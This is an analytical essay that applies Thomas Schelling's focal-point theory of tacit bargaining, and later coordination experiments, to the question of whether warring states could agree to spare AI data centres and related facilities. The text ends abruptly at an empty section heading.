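# Limits on targets that an enemy can recognise, and which could hold in conflicts over AI

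## How enemies can agree on limits without talking

A limited war is one in which at least one side deliberately holds back means, targets or places that it could use or attack. States have fought such wars for centuries, but most of the theory dates from the 1950s, when American strategists such as Bernard Brodie, Henry Kissinger and Robert Osgood grew unhappy with the Eisenhower-era policy of relying heavily on the threat of nuclear retaliation. They wanted to know whether the United States could fight the Soviet Union or its allies without the war becoming nuclear. Kilgour and Zagare (2007) recount this history in *Explaining Limited Conflicts* and describe the theory's best-known product, Herman Kahn's 1965 escalation ladder, which arranges the actions in a conflict by severity on 44 rungs.

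Data centres became a new class of target in 2026, when Iranian drones struck some in the Gulf and Russia and Ukraine struck each other's. Anyone who now proposes that states should spare some kind of AI facility has to answer the old question of whether an enemy would notice the restraint, understand it and return it.

### Why enemies would want a limit

The standard answer comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) treats pure conflict, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss, as a special case that fits a war of extermination and little else. In most wars, some outcomes are worse for both sides than others. Suppose two states fight over something worth 20 to each of them. A limited war does each side damage worth 10, and an unlimited war does each side damage worth 100. The winner of the limited war ends up 10 ahead and the loser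 10 behind. The winner of the unlimited war ends up 80 behind, so either state would do better to lose the limited war than to win the unlimited one.

That gives both sides a reason to want a limit but doesn't guarantee one, because each side would still prefer to escalate if it thought the other would then give up.

Enemies in wartime find it hard to negotiate limits openly because they have few ways to talk and little reason to believe each other. Schelling noted that even a willingness to negotiate can look like eagerness to quit. One side may also prefer to leave the limits vague, to keep the other afraid of what might come. The remaining option is tacit bargaining, which means reaching an understanding with an opponent through conduct, without an explicit agreement.

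### The meeting-place question

Schelling's chapter "Bargaining, Communication, and Limited War" begins with people who have no quarrel. He asked respondents where they would go to meet someone in New York City if they had not arranged a place, could not communicate, and knew the other person had the same instructions. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station. Asked to guess the time as well, nearly all chose noon.

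Grand Central isn't an especially good place to meet, but each person was trying to guess where the other would expect him to go, knowing that the other was doing the same, and both could settle on the station because it stood out. Schelling called such an option a focal point, meaning one that people converge on without talking because each expects the other to notice it. A focal point has to be salient, which means that it stands out from the alternatives to both sides. That it stands out must also be common knowledge, something each side knows, knows the other knows, and so on.

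Being unique matters as much as being striking. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose a crossroads each chose a different one.

Schelling called his sample unscientific, and he suspected that people chose Grand Central partly because he had asked in New Haven, Connecticut, whose residents would arrive in New York by train. A later post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *Is Grand Central Station still a focal point?* (2005), supports his suspicion. Its writer had visited Manhattan many times but had not set foot in Grand Central for about twenty years, and when he took the train he usually got off at Penn Station. Which option stands out depends on who is choosing and when. A distinction that is obvious to every lawyer in one capital may never occur to the air force planners in another.

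Schelling then tried games in which the players preferred different outcomes. In one, two people won money only if both wrote "heads" or both wrote "tails", but heads paid $3 to player A and $2 to player B, and tails paid the reverse. Sixteen of 22 A's chose heads, and so did 15 of 22 B's, though matching on tails would have paid them more. Schelling thought this substantially better than chance, but if every A is paired with every B, they match only 58 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for coin-tossing. The B's earn on average almost exactly what they would have earned by tossing coins.

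A more warlike game produced a stronger result. Two commanders who could not communicate each had to order troops to occupy a line on a map, and they avoided a battle only if they chose the same line. About six in ten players on each side drew their line exactly along the map's one river. The others scattered over 14 different lines and hardly ever matched. Many of those who chose the river may have wanted a better boundary, but they could not expect the enemy to pick any other. Still, six in ten on each side means that only about four pairs in ten would have avoided the battle, so a limit that seems natural can still fail.

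Schelling extended the results of these games to war by analogy, without testing them on governments. He proposed that limits in war are similar bargains, in which one side leaves something alone, the other leaves something comparable alone, and each comes to count on the other's restraint. On this view, the limits must differ in kind from the alternatives, since no particular amount stands out from the amounts next to it. The two sides may also have to accept a limit that favours one of them, because it is the only one they can both recognise.

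Schelling's main examples come from the Korean War. The Yalu River, which forms most of the border between North Korea and China, gave both sides an unmistakable boundary for the fighting. Neither side used nuclear weapons, and Schelling thought that using none was a far easier limit to keep than any restriction on their size or targets.

### Two doubts about the theory

An essay on Schelling in Military Strategy Magazine objects that he assumed opponents who weigh their losses and settle before those losses grow too large, when some will accept any loss. The essay also points out that a war can include both bargaining and all-or-nothing disputes. In Korea, both sides treated the return of prisoners as non-negotiable while they bargained over nearly everything else. This second point does little to weaken the theory, since the war stayed limited while the prisoner dispute dragged on. The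 first is more serious because, in the arithmetic above, the interest in limits depends on the loser being able to bear losing. A government that believed a rival's AI project would end its independence might not think it could bear that.

The other doubt comes from formal theory. Kilgour and Zagare built a game in which a Challenger may start a conflict and a Defender may concede, resist at the same level, or escalate. They assumed that both players recognise one "saliency", or threshold. Both know for certain whether anyone has crossed it, and both would treat crossing it as a substantial escalation. They then asked when the fighting would stay below this threshold.

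When the players know each other's preferences, limited conflict never happens. The Challenger either does not attack, or attacks and the Defender concedes at once. Limited conflict becomes possible only when the Challenger is unsure whether the Defender would resist at the lower level. The Challenger then attacks expecting a concession, meets resistance, and declines to escalate because it expects the Defender to match it. Even under this uncertainty, the Defender usually concedes.

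The result assumes that both sides prefer peace to a limited war. Kilgour and Zagare say that limited wars are easy to explain when one side wants the small war. Their model is still useful here because the players start with a perfectly clear line, yet limited war remains rare. A recognisable line doesn't keep a war small unless each side also expects the other to respond if it crosses the line.

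### Holding back, noticing and understanding

People who discuss limits often treat three separate events as one: one side holds back, the other side notices, and it understands where the limit lies.

A spared category is a class of targets that an attacker could hit but chooses not to. If a state attacks its rival's data centres for a month and never hits the power stations that feed them, the power stations may be a spared category. But the state may instead have run short of missiles, or not yet reached the power stations on its target list.

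Even if an attacker holds back on purpose, its rival still has to notice, and the rival's officers are busy dealing with the targets that were hit. To see the restraint, someone has to keep a list of what the attacker could have hit but didn't.

Suppose somebody does. A month of strikes on data centres alone is consistent with several different limits: no power stations, nothing that civilians depend on, nothing near a large city, or nothing outside one province. If the attacker meant to rule out power stations but the rival thinks the limit is the province, the rival may bomb a power station in the corresponding province of the attacker's country and believe that it is keeping to the rules. The attacker will see a violation. Schelling saw a related danger in retaliation at a time and place of the retaliator's choosing. A local attack at least marks out a place, but retaliation somewhere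 else leaves its victim guessing what the new boundaries are.

Even if the rival guesses correctly, it has no reason to show restraint in return unless it believes the attacker will recognise that restraint as a response.

### What an AI facility is, and why a rival might attack one

The phrase "AI facility" covers several things, and a promise to spare one may leave the others exposed. A data centre is a building full of servers, with the equipment that powers and cools them. A frontier data centre has enough specialised chips to train or run the most capable AI models. It depends on the plants that make the chips, the power supply, and engineers and other staff. It also holds the stored model, a very large file of numbers. An attacker who destroys the building destroys the model only if the owner kept no copy elsewhere.

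In *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in October 2026, Connor Martin wrote that data centres are hard to defend because they are big and immobile, and hard to replace because they are expensive and slow to build. An ordinary one covers about 100,000 square feet, while the developers of the Stargate campus in the United Arab Emirates first planned for ten square miles. Many sites also serve more than one purpose. Two of the three Yandex data centres that Ukraine hit that month handled both everyday cloud services and AI work.

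A rival might want to slow down the other side's AI. The three supercomputers of Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, ran on American-designed chips that Russia cannot easily replace. The Moscow Times, in *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026), reported that the Ukrainian strikes added to the troubles of an industry already short of chips and electricity. Martin expected almost no effect on the global race, since by one Russian university's estimate Russia was already three to five years behind. The strikes are therefore weak evidence of how states would behave if the target were one of the leaders' frontier data centres.

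Disruption is another motive. ABC News, in *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services and derail AI research* (2026), carried an Associated Press account of lasting interruptions to banking, ride-hailing and online shopping across Russia, and of arbitration courts that reportedly postponed hearings. An attacker may also want to remove computing that the enemy's armed forces use. CNews, in *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026), reported that the Russian defence ministry justified a 2 December strike on a data centre in Dnipro by saying the site helped Ukrainian forces process intelligence and satellite images. This is one belligerent's claim about a site shared by civilian and military users, and outsiders have little means of checking it.

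Retaliation has not produced a limit on attacking data centres. Ukraine hit the Yandex sites in response to Russian strikes on its own data centres, and the Dnipro strike shows that Russia did not stop afterwards. States might also threaten such attacks in peacetime to stop a rival from getting too far ahead in AI, as in the 2025 proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

### Five questions about any proposed line

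A line, in what follows, is a boundary between kinds of target, place or weapon that both sides could observe. Whoever has to judge a proposed one should ask:

1. Is it a difference of kind? "No chip plants" names a category. "Fewer than five data centres a month" names an amount, and nothing about five makes it a better stopping place than six.
2. Can the other side observe it? Kilgour and Zagare made certainty about a crossing part of their definition. With AI facilities this is often the difficulty, since a satellite can photograph a building but not the work that its chips are doing.
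3. Was the spared category worth attacking? A state that leaves alone something useless to it, or out of its reach, has given its enemy no evidence of restraint.
4. Do both sides gain by keeping it? The gains needn't be equal, but the side that does worse must still prefer the line to having none. A state with few data centres of its own gets little out of a mutual promise to spare them.
5. Does it survive one violation? Drones go astray, and commanders exceed their orders. Schelling thought that sides may respect a rule partly because, once it breaks, they cannot be sure of finding another in time. That fear discourages a deliberate crossing, but it can also lead a government to treat a single stray hit as the end of the rule.

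## Why a difference of kind is easier to keep than a difference of degree

Schelling's theory relies heavily on the claim that a category makes a better limit than an amount. He argued for it in an appendix on nuclear weapons in *The Strategy of Conflict* and returned to it in *Arms and Influence* (Schelling, 1966). Isegoria's blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) reprints the main passages from the later book.

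### Ten nuclear weapons, or eleven

By the late 1950s the United States had nuclear weapons small enough for ground troops to use against local targets. Some strategists concluded that these weapons were just another kind of artillery, and that using them would not turn a limited war into a different sort of war. Schelling accepted that the physical difference between these and conventional weapons had nearly disappeared, but he thought that physical differences had little to do with where enemies stop. The ground a hundred miles north of the Soviet–Iranian border was much like the ground a hundred miles south of it, but everyone expected the border to matter.

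*Arms and Influence* makes the argument by considering the alternatives to "none". Suppose two enemies accept that each may use some nuclear weapons. If ten are allowed, why not eleven, or a hundred? If the weapons may hit only troops in the field, how close to a village can the troops be? If they are allowed only in desperate situations, how desperate? Even a single exception, for one uniquely important bridge, makes the next target easier to justify, since some other target is always nearly as important. Any of these rules might be sensible, but an enemy could not tell from its opponent's actions alone which one the opponent had adopted, whereas it could recognise "none" at once.

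He said the same of poison gas, which the belligerents of the Second World War held back from using against each other. They could have allowed gas only against soldiers, only in defence, or only after a warning, and Schelling conceded that some of these rules might have been fairer to both sides. But each side could only guess which rule the other would propose, and a wrong first guess might have ruined the chance of any limit. The European belligerents had signed the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which outlawed chemical weapons in war. Schelling thought the protocol gave them an agreement they could choose to keep, with reprisal as the penalty for breaking it, but he didn't think it explained their restraint.

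An amount is also hard to hold once the two sides have settled on it. In Schelling's example, a negotiator who has demanded 60 per cent of something can fall back to 50 and hold firm there, because everyone can see why he would stop at half. If he falls back to 49, the other side will assume that he is going to keep conceding. A retreating army can make a stand at a river for the same reason, since no spot just behind the river is an obvious place to stop.

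A numerical limit is also hard to keep because each side does its own counting. Suppose two states agreed to a limit of ten strikes a month against each other's data centres. They would have to agree on whether six hits on one campus make one strike or six, and whether a drone that came down in the car park counts. Their tallies would soon differ. A ban on striking data centres leaves much less to argue about, although the states would still have to agree on what a data centre is.

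Schelling proposed a way to test the idea. Several people separately write out a limit on the use of nuclear weapons, in as much detail as they like, and win a prize only if they all write the same thing. They may restrict the size of the weapons, the targets, the rate of use or anything else. He predicted that people who wrote something simple and absolute would find partners, and that those who wrote anything more elaborate would find few or none. He reported no results, and he allowed that the exercise would not prove which limits are stable. The players also care only about the prize, while a government cares a good deal about which limit it ends up with, and the experiments described below suggest that this makes a large difference.

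### Where a limit gets its authority

If small nuclear weapons are physically so similar to large conventional ones, something else must separate them, and Schelling's answer was tradition. People expect armies to use bows and arrows whenever that is convenient, but they don't expect armies to use nuclear weapons that way. He wrote that a limit's authority comes from these expectations, not from the thing they are attached to.

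Governments can therefore strengthen a distinction or wear it away. Schelling suggested that a government wanting to be free to use nuclear weapons should use nuclear explosives for earth-moving projects in poor countries, to make them seem ordinary. A government wanting to preserve the distinction should negotiate a suspension of nuclear tests, and he thought even a long public discussion of one would probably help. In *Arms and Influence* he went further, saying that if the United States had wanted to be free to use nuclear weapons later, it would have had a strong case for using them in Korea even without any military need. He also expected the inhibition to largely disappear after the first use, since neither side could rely on "none" as the limit again in the next war.

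In 1964 President Lyndon Johnson said that using nuclear weapons would be a political decision of the highest order, because nobody had done so for nineteen years. Schelling also thought those nineteen years were part of the reason. In a preface added in 2008, he counted more than sixty years without their use, including five or six wars in which one side had nuclear weapons and did not use them. He called this the most astonishing development since he wrote the book.

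The record fits his theory, and fear of direct retaliation cannot explain all of the restraint, since the United States held back in Vietnam and Britain held back in the Falklands against enemies that had no nuclear weapons. However, the record doesn't show how much the clear line contributed. People already found nuclear weapons and gas horrifying, and that horror might have restrained governments even if the line had been less clear. People don't feel the same horror about bombing servers. A rule that spared data centres would be easy to recognise, but it would start with no tradition behind it and several attacks in 2026 as precedents against it.

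### Why an arbitrary border will do

National borders work in much the same way. Schelling called them "legalistic" limits, meaning that they look like law although no law forces a government to treat a small crossing as a new kind of war. If Western troops had crossed the Soviet border, they would have had no other obvious place to stop. The Soviet government would then have had to choose between responding dramatically and admitting that its territory was open to a gradually expanding war. The border was useful to both sides because neither could find a better line.

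It doesn't matter much if nobody remembers why a border was drawn where it is. In Korea the fighting had two natural places to settle: the 38th parallel and the "waist", the narrow part of the peninsula further north, where an army could stop without signalling that it meant to go on. The line between mainland China and Taiwan was the water's edge. If the Nationalist army had kept a strip of the mainland, or lost a strip of the island, it would have had a front line that could move a mile at a time.

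The 38th parallel shows that a difference of degree can become a difference of kind if enough people have already treated it as one. It differs from the 37th only by amount, but it became a category because mapmakers print it and because the United States and the Soviet Union had divided Korea along it in 1945. Schelling remarked that lines of latitude may be arbitrary but they are "on everybody's map".

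Some amounts stand out even without a precedent. When Schelling asked 40 people to divide $100 with a partner they could not talk to, 36 claimed $50. This suggests that one strike for one strike might work as a limit, but the two sides would have to agree on what should be equal. *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) reviews experiments that Alvin Roth and his colleagues ran around 1980, in which two players bargained over 100 points. Each point gave a player a one per cent chance of winning a prize, and the two players' prizes had different values. Players who knew only their own prize tended to split the points equally. When both knew both prizes, they often agreed on the split that gave them equal expected winnings instead. Similarly, if one state loses a frontier data centre and destroys an ordinary server hall in return, it has taken one site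 for one site, but it may not consider the exchange equal, even if its rival does.

### A game with ten lines

Suppose two armies must each choose one of ten possible stopping lines without communicating. If they choose the same line, each gains 4; otherwise they fight and gain nothing.

If nothing distinguishes the lines, each army can only choose at random. The two armies then have a one in ten chance of picking the same line, so each gains 0.4 on average.

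Now suppose that one line follows a river and each army picks it 90 per cent of the time. Both pick it 81 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9). If each army spreads its remaining choices evenly over the other nine lines, they also match on one of those about 0.1 per cent of the time. Each army's expected gain is then about 3.2, or eight times as much as before, although the river has not changed the value of any line. If each army picks the river only 60 per cent of the time, roughly as often as Schelling's players did on his map, they match about 38 per cent of the time and each expects to gain about 1.5.

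The game also explains why a faint sign can be enough. An army that picks the river gains 4 whenever the other army picks it too, so it should pick the river as soon as it thinks the other is slightly more likely to go there than to any other single line. The other army reasons the same way, and each becomes surer of the river as the other does. With ten evenly spaced, unmarked lines, neither army has a reason to expect the other at one line rather than another. Limits on the number of strikes a month have the same problem, because no number except zero stands out.

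Now suppose the river favours army A, so that stopping there gives A 5 and B 3, while stopping at a certain ridge gives A 3 and B 5. Army B would prefer the ridge. But if A picks the river 90 per cent of the time and the ridge about 1 per cent of the time, B expects 2.7 from the river and about 0.06 from the ridge. Army B should therefore stop at the river, as Schelling expected.

His conclusion depends on how sure B is. If the river and the ridge are the only two plausible lines, B should choose the river only if it thinks A is at least 62.5 per cent likely to choose it too. B needs less confidence when there are many other plausible lines, because A is then less likely to choose any particular one of them. A disadvantaged side is therefore most likely to refuse a line when one other line is nearly as obvious.

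In the game, each army chooses once and keeps its word, and neither gains by pretending to stop, so it can show how two sides could find a line but not whether they would keep to it under pressure. Kilgour and Zagare's model suggests that, to keep to it, each side must also expect the other to respond if the line is crossed.

### Firebreaks and saliencies

Herman Kahn and Richard Smoke both tried to say which lines matter as a war gets worse. In *On Escalation* (1965), Kahn described a ladder on which each rung is only a little worse than the one below, but he sorted the rungs into seven groups and put a threshold between each group and the next. He also called these thresholds firebreaks, after the cleared strips of ground that keep a forest fire from spreading. They include differences of kind such as the first use of nuclear weapons, the first attack on a superpower's homeland and, at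 the highest threshold, the first deliberate attack on cities.

Smoke, a political scientist, based his definition of escalation on such lines in *War: Controlling Escalation* (1977). He held that a state escalates when it crosses a saliency, a conspicuous line that marks the current limits of the war, and cannot know all the consequences, including whether its action and the enemy's reaction will lead to further crossings. By this definition, sending one aircraft against a new class of target is escalation, but doubling the number of raids on airfields may not be.

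Smoke's definition is more useful than a ladder for judging a particular proposal. A ladder is an analyst's ordering, which the two enemies may never have seen or may disagree with. Smoke's definition depends on where those enemies have actually stopped so far. If a war has already included strikes on data centres, another such strike crosses no limit, even if it ranks high on a ladder.

More recent work still treats some amounts as thresholds. *Threading the Needle*, a Texas National Security Review article about conventional war between nuclear powers, lists four sorts of threshold: geography, targets, the scale and type of the forces used, and time. Scale and time are matters of degree. The article includes them because policymakers tend to see a larger operation as riskier, and because a longer one leaves more time for accidents and anger. These reasons seem right about the danger, and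 a state that wants to avoid a wider war should care how much force it uses, since enemies react to it. But an enemy still can't tell from an operation's smaller size where the attacker will stop. The article's practical advice to American planners uses limits of kind. It recommends preparing operations that respect geographic boundaries, or that leave alone certain systems that can serve both nuclear and conventional forces.

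Respecting more thresholds also makes it harder for an army to win, according to the article, so its author expects successful limited operations against a nuclear power to be rare. If a limit makes victory impossible for one side, that side will be under pressure to break it, however clearly both sides can recognise it.

### Kissinger's case for limits inside nuclear war

The best-known argument against Schelling's "none" came from Henry Kissinger, then at Harvard, in *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy* (1957). Kissinger worried that nobody would believe an American threat to start an all-out nuclear war over distant territory, and he thought the United States could more credibly threaten a limited nuclear war. In his view, the two sides could restrict the size of the weapons and the choice of targets, and both would have an overwhelming interest in keeping to these limits because the alternative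 was mutual destruction.

Schelling replied, in effect, that two governments may share that interest, and even be desperate for a limit, yet still fail to settle on the same one.

Within a few years Kissinger changed his mind, arguing in a 1960 essay and then in *The Necessity for Choice* (1961) that the West should rely more on conventional forces. One of his reasons was that the American armed services and the allies could not agree on what a limited nuclear war would look like. Schelling's problem had arisen within one side, whose members could talk freely. If they could not settle on a version of "some", the enemy had little chance of guessing it. Another reason was the growth of the Soviet nuclear arsenal, which would have weakened his 1957 argument even if everyone had agreed on the rules. His reversal therefore supports Schelling only in part, and no war has tested the two views.

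Schelling didn't claim that one nuclear explosion must lead to all-out war. He thought that if the United States ever used nuclear weapons in a local conflict, it should worry less about the disputed territory than about the precedents it was setting for later wars. He compared this with a teacher arguing with a pupil. Once the pupil pulls a knife, the teacher's first concern is no longer what the argument was about. On this view, governments can find a new limit after breaking an old one, but they have to do it quickly, and the old limit gives them little help because its failure has shown that agreed limits can be broken.

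### What the experiments found

Economists have since repeated and extended Schelling's informal games with controlled designs and cash payments.

Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, asked people to answer open questions, such as naming a flower. Some could give any answer they liked, while others tried to give the same answer as an unseen partner. Those trying to match gave the same few answers much more often. Other researchers have replicated this many times, and it is solid evidence that focal points help people coordinate when neither cares which answer they settle on.

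Enemies do care, and Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, tested what happens then. Their players each chose between two options, labelled "X" and "Y", and won money only if they matched. When every match paid both players $5, 76 per cent chose X, so two players drawn at random would have matched 64 per cent of the time.

The experimenters then made each option slightly better for a different player, so that a match paid one of them $5 and the other $5.10. The expected rate of matching fell to 38 per cent, below the 50 per cent that two people would get by tossing coins. It was 46 per cent with payments of $5 and $6, and 47 per cent with payments of $5 and $10.

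At $6 and $10, most players on both sides chose the option that paid them more. At $5.10, oddly, players who would earn more from X chose it less often than players who would earn less from it. The matching rate of 38 per cent implies that roughly a quarter of the favoured players chose X, against roughly three quarters of the others. It looks as if many people on each side tried to give way and so failed to match. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2025) also found that players sometimes don't take the advantage a cue gives them. Two governments could fail in the same way if one observed a limit that suited its enemy while the enemy observed a different one.

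Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2013), in *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems*, got more encouraging results from a game that looks more like a territorial dispute. Two players saw a grid with a base for each of them and some discs worth money. Each secretly claimed the discs they wanted. If any claims overlapped, both players got nothing. Otherwise, each kept what they had claimed. In some games one disc lay near each base. In others each disc was equally far from both bases, so position gave the players no obvious way to divide them.

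When two discs were worth 6 and 5, about three quarters of the players on each side claimed the nearer disc. The table gives the share of the available money that players could expect to earn, as reported in a review by Isoni and colleagues.

| Values of the two discs | Each disc near one base | Discs equally distant | Gain from the cue (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 84.4% | 46.7% | 37.7 |
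| 6 and 5 | 64.8% | 48.6% | 16.2 |
| 8 and 3 | 51.4% | 45.7% | 5.7 |
| 10 and 1 | 36.9% | 35.0% | 1.9 |

The cue helped when the values were 6 and 5, and somewhat at 8 and 3. At 10 and 1 its effect was too small to distinguish from chance. Unlike in the experiment with X and Y, then, a slight disadvantage didn't prevent coordination. Part of the reason may be that nearness connects each player to a particular disc, while the letter X had no connection to any player. Limits in war are usually more like the discs, because they concern who keeps or spares what, and this is some reason to give the 2013 results more weight.

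Governments have far more at stake than students playing for a few pounds, so these experiments may not predict how governments behave. Melanie Parravano and Odile Poulsen tested the effect of stakes on a modest scale in 2015 by dividing all the payments in such games by ten or multiplying them by three. Larger payments led more players to choose the salient option when their interests agreed, but not when their interests conflicted. Nobody can run the test with stakes like those of a war, where failing to coordinate means disaster and not just a lost prize. Those stakes ought to make players more willing to accept an unfavourable line, though they might also make them more afraid of accepting one.

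Real enemies seldom know exactly what a limit is worth to each other, but this ignorance may not soften the conflict between them. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) expected that it would, but in *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining*, players who knew only their own payments did no better than players who knew that their interests conflicted, and possibly a little worse. They did not ignore what they knew about their own gains. Players who knew neither side's exact payments did better, though not as well as players with no conflict at all.

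The review also describes two findings that bear on governments. Stefania Sitzia and Jiwei Zheng had pairs of people play as a single side, and the pairs chose the focal option more often than individuals did, especially when the payments were nearly equal. This is mildly reassuring, since committees usually make decisions about war. Matthew Jackson and Yiqing Xing matched players from India and the United States in games with three coloured options. Indian players were more likely than Americans to follow the prompt when the experimenters highlighted an option that paid the players unequally, while Americans responded more to a highlighted option that paid both players the same. So people from two countries can respond differently to the same signal, even when all of them can see it.

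All these players made one choice and could not signal. Schelling thought that focal points would keep much of their power when people could talk. *Efficiency, Equality, and Labeling* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2014) tested this by giving players 90 seconds to make and revise their claims in full view of each other. The players mostly made sure that no money was wasted, then shared it as equally as they could. Nearness influenced who got the larger share only when several divisions were equally good on both counts. Arbitrary lines seem to matter most when the parties can't negotiate, and enemies often can't in the first days of a war.

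### When the line favours one side

Almost any limit on attacking AI facilities would favour somebody. A rule that spared frontier data centres, for example, would favour the state with the most of them. Some of Schelling's games suggest that the disadvantaged side would often accept such a line. In one, players A, B and C each had to write the three letters in the same order. If all three matched, the player whose letter came first won $3, the second won $2 and the third won $1. Alphabetical order gave C the smallest prize, but 14 of 16 C's chose it, as did 9 of 12 A's and 10 of 12 B's. At those rates, three players would all match about 55 per cent of the time, compared with less than 3 per cent if each chose an order at random.

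The later experiments show that this acceptance is fragile, and one of them suggests why. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng wanted to separate the effect of getting less than the other player from the effect of preferring a different outcome, since the two usually occur together. In their "pizza night" game, a couple must meet at one of two pizza restaurants. She likes pizza more than he does, so she comes out ahead at either place, but he has no reason to prefer one restaurant to the other. Players coordinated better in this game than in the version where each restaurant suited one of them, even when the payments were as unequal as 17 and 4. They coordinated less well than players with equal payments, but the main obstacle to coordination was having another option to hold out for.

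When a limit is worse for one side, the experiments suggest looking for a rival limit which that side would prefer and could plausibly expect its enemy to recognise, before asking how much worse it does under the original. For example, instead of a rule that spares data centres, a state with few frontier data centres of its own might propose that both sides spare power grids or everything on their home territory. If either alternative is about as conspicuous as the rule on data centres, each side has a reason to act on the limit it prefers.

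Rival focal points make it harder to coordinate, even when both are fair. In a 1992 experiment by Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, two players needed four aces between them to win £10, and each demanded a share without knowing the other's demand. If one player held three aces and the other held one, they could split the money equally or in proportion to the aces. About half of the players in each position demanded £5. A third of those with one ace asked for only £2.50, which left £2.50 unclaimed whenever the other player had asked for £5. Of those with three aces, 12 per cent asked for £7.50, and twice as many asked for £6, which matched neither principle. When each player held two aces, both principles gave an equal split, and 95 per cent asked for £5.

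A public statement can settle which candidate limit prevails, and it tends to favour whoever makes it. Russell Cooper and his colleagues (1993) ran a game in which one way of coordinating gave the first player 600 points and the second 200, and the other gave the reverse. Without communication, pairs reached the first player's favourite outcome 19 per cent of the time. When the first player could send a single non-binding message, they reached it 96 per cent of the time. The second players accepted 200 points instead of 600 because the message led them to expect the first player to choose that outcome. A government that is early to name a limit that suits it may gain in the same way, provided that its rival hears the proposal and does not answer with another.

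## What an observer can infer from the targets that were spared

If neither government has named a limit, each has to infer the other's from what it hits and what it spares. A short calculation helps to explain why an enemy may not recognise that an army is holding back.

### Ten strikes and no power stations

Suppose a state under attack notices that none of its power stations has been hit. Its analysts consider two possibilities. The attacker may be sparing power stations on purpose, in which case it would hit one only by mistake, in 2 per cent of its strikes. Or it may have no such limit, in which case 30 per cent of its strikes would hit them. The analysts initially think these equally likely, and assume that under either policy the strikes are independent of one another.

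A restrained attacker would make ten strikes without hitting a power station 81.7 per cent of the time (0.98¹⁰). An unrestrained attacker would do so only 2.8 per cent of the time (0.7¹⁰). Because the analysts began at even odds, the probability they should now assign to restraint is 81.7 divided by the sum of 81.7 and 2.8, or about 97 per cent.

Suppose one of the ten strikes hit a power station. A restrained attacker would have exactly one such hit 16.7 per cent of the time, and an unrestrained attacker 12.1 per cent. The observer's belief that the attacker is restrained would then be about 58 per cent, slightly higher than it started.

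Finally, suppose power stations were never an attractive target, so that even an unrestrained attacker would hit one in only 5 per cent of its strikes. It would then make ten strikes without hitting one about 60 per cent of the time. An observer who saw ten strikes spare power stations would again put the probability of restraint at about 58 per cent.

| Hits on power stations in ten strikes | Belief in restraint if an unrestrained attacker would hit them 30% of the time | Belief in restraint if it would hit them 5% of the time |
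|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 58% |
| One | 58% | 35% |
| Two | 6% | 17% |

Sparing a target that the attacker had no reason to hit is weak evidence of restraint, and one error can cancel most of the evidence from earlier strikes. In the first case, each clean strike multiplies the odds of restraint by 1.4 (0.98 divided by 0.70), while each hit on a power station divides them by 15 (0.30 divided by 0.02), so one hit cancels about eight clean strikes. In the second case, the analysts would need about 108 clean strikes in a row to reach 97 per cent.

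These numbers are invented, and the result depends on them. If the attacker's weapons are so inaccurate that 10 per cent of its strikes would hit a power station by mistake, one hit on a power station in ten strikes leaves belief in its restraint at 76 per cent instead of 58. If the error rate is 0.5 per cent, belief falls to 28 per cent, because the victim is less likely to believe the hit was a mistake. The result also depends on the initial belief: analysts who start with only a 10 per cent belief in restraint reach 76 per cent after ten clean strikes, but only 13 per cent if one of the ten hits a power station.

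The least realistic assumption is that the strikes are independent. An air force usually works through a list of targets, and if all ten strikes came from one night's list, the absence of power stations is closer to one observation than to ten. One such observation raises an even chance only to 58 per cent.

### Other reasons for leaving a target alone

The calculation also allowed for only two kinds of attacker. A real attacker may leave power stations alone because they are out of range, air defences stop its missiles, it is short of munitions, or it is saving them for later.

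Suppose the analysts add a third possibility, that the attacker wants to hit power stations but can't, and give all three an equal chance. Ten clean strikes then cut the chance that the attacker is both willing and able to below 2 per cent. But restraint ends up at only 44 per cent and inability at 54 per cent, because an attacker that can't hit power stations always has a clean record. More clean strikes would only make inability more likely, so the analysts need another kind of evidence.

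Analysts can judge range by checking whether the attacker has hit anything equally far away. To allow for air defence, they have to count the missiles that the defences shot down, and where those were heading, as well as the ones that landed. Suppose an unrestrained attacker aims 30 per cent of its strikes at power stations and the defences stop five out of six of these. Analysts who count only the damage will see power stations hit in 5 per cent of strikes. Ten strikes without damage to a power station should then raise their belief in restraint only to about 62 per cent, slightly more than in the table because the defences would also stop most stray hits. Anyone trying to infer Iran's intentions from the Gulf data centres it did not damage in 2026 has the same problem.

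A shortage of munitions is harder to see from outside, but it doesn't last forever. If the attacker returns to its earlier rate of fire and still spares power stations, a shortage becomes a poor explanation.

Saving a target for later is the hardest motive to tell from restraint, because the attacker really is holding back. The German air force, the Luftwaffe, left London alone for almost a year after the war began in 1939. *The Road to Total War* (Sallagar, 1969), a study for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the United States Air Force, found no moral scruple behind this. The Luftwaffe had no suitable bases until Germany conquered the Low Countries and France. Hitler also saw bombing cities mainly as a psychological weapon to use against an enemy who was already beaten. Most of all, he hoped that Britain would agree to a settlement.

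By the summer of 1940, a lack of bases could no longer explain why Germany was not bombing London. Richards, in *The Rationale behind the Blitz*, counts German bombers in action over Britain on 77 of the 98 nights from 1 June to 6 September. An observer in London could reasonably have concluded that Germany was sparing the capital on purpose, and would have been right. Hitler's directive of 1 August forbade terror attacks on cities without his express permission. But the observer would have been wrong to expect this limit to last. A memorandum of 30 June by General Alfred Jodl, one of Hitler's closest military advisers, had already listed terror attacks among the means of defeating Britain and proposed to announce them as reprisals.

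### Restraint that costs something

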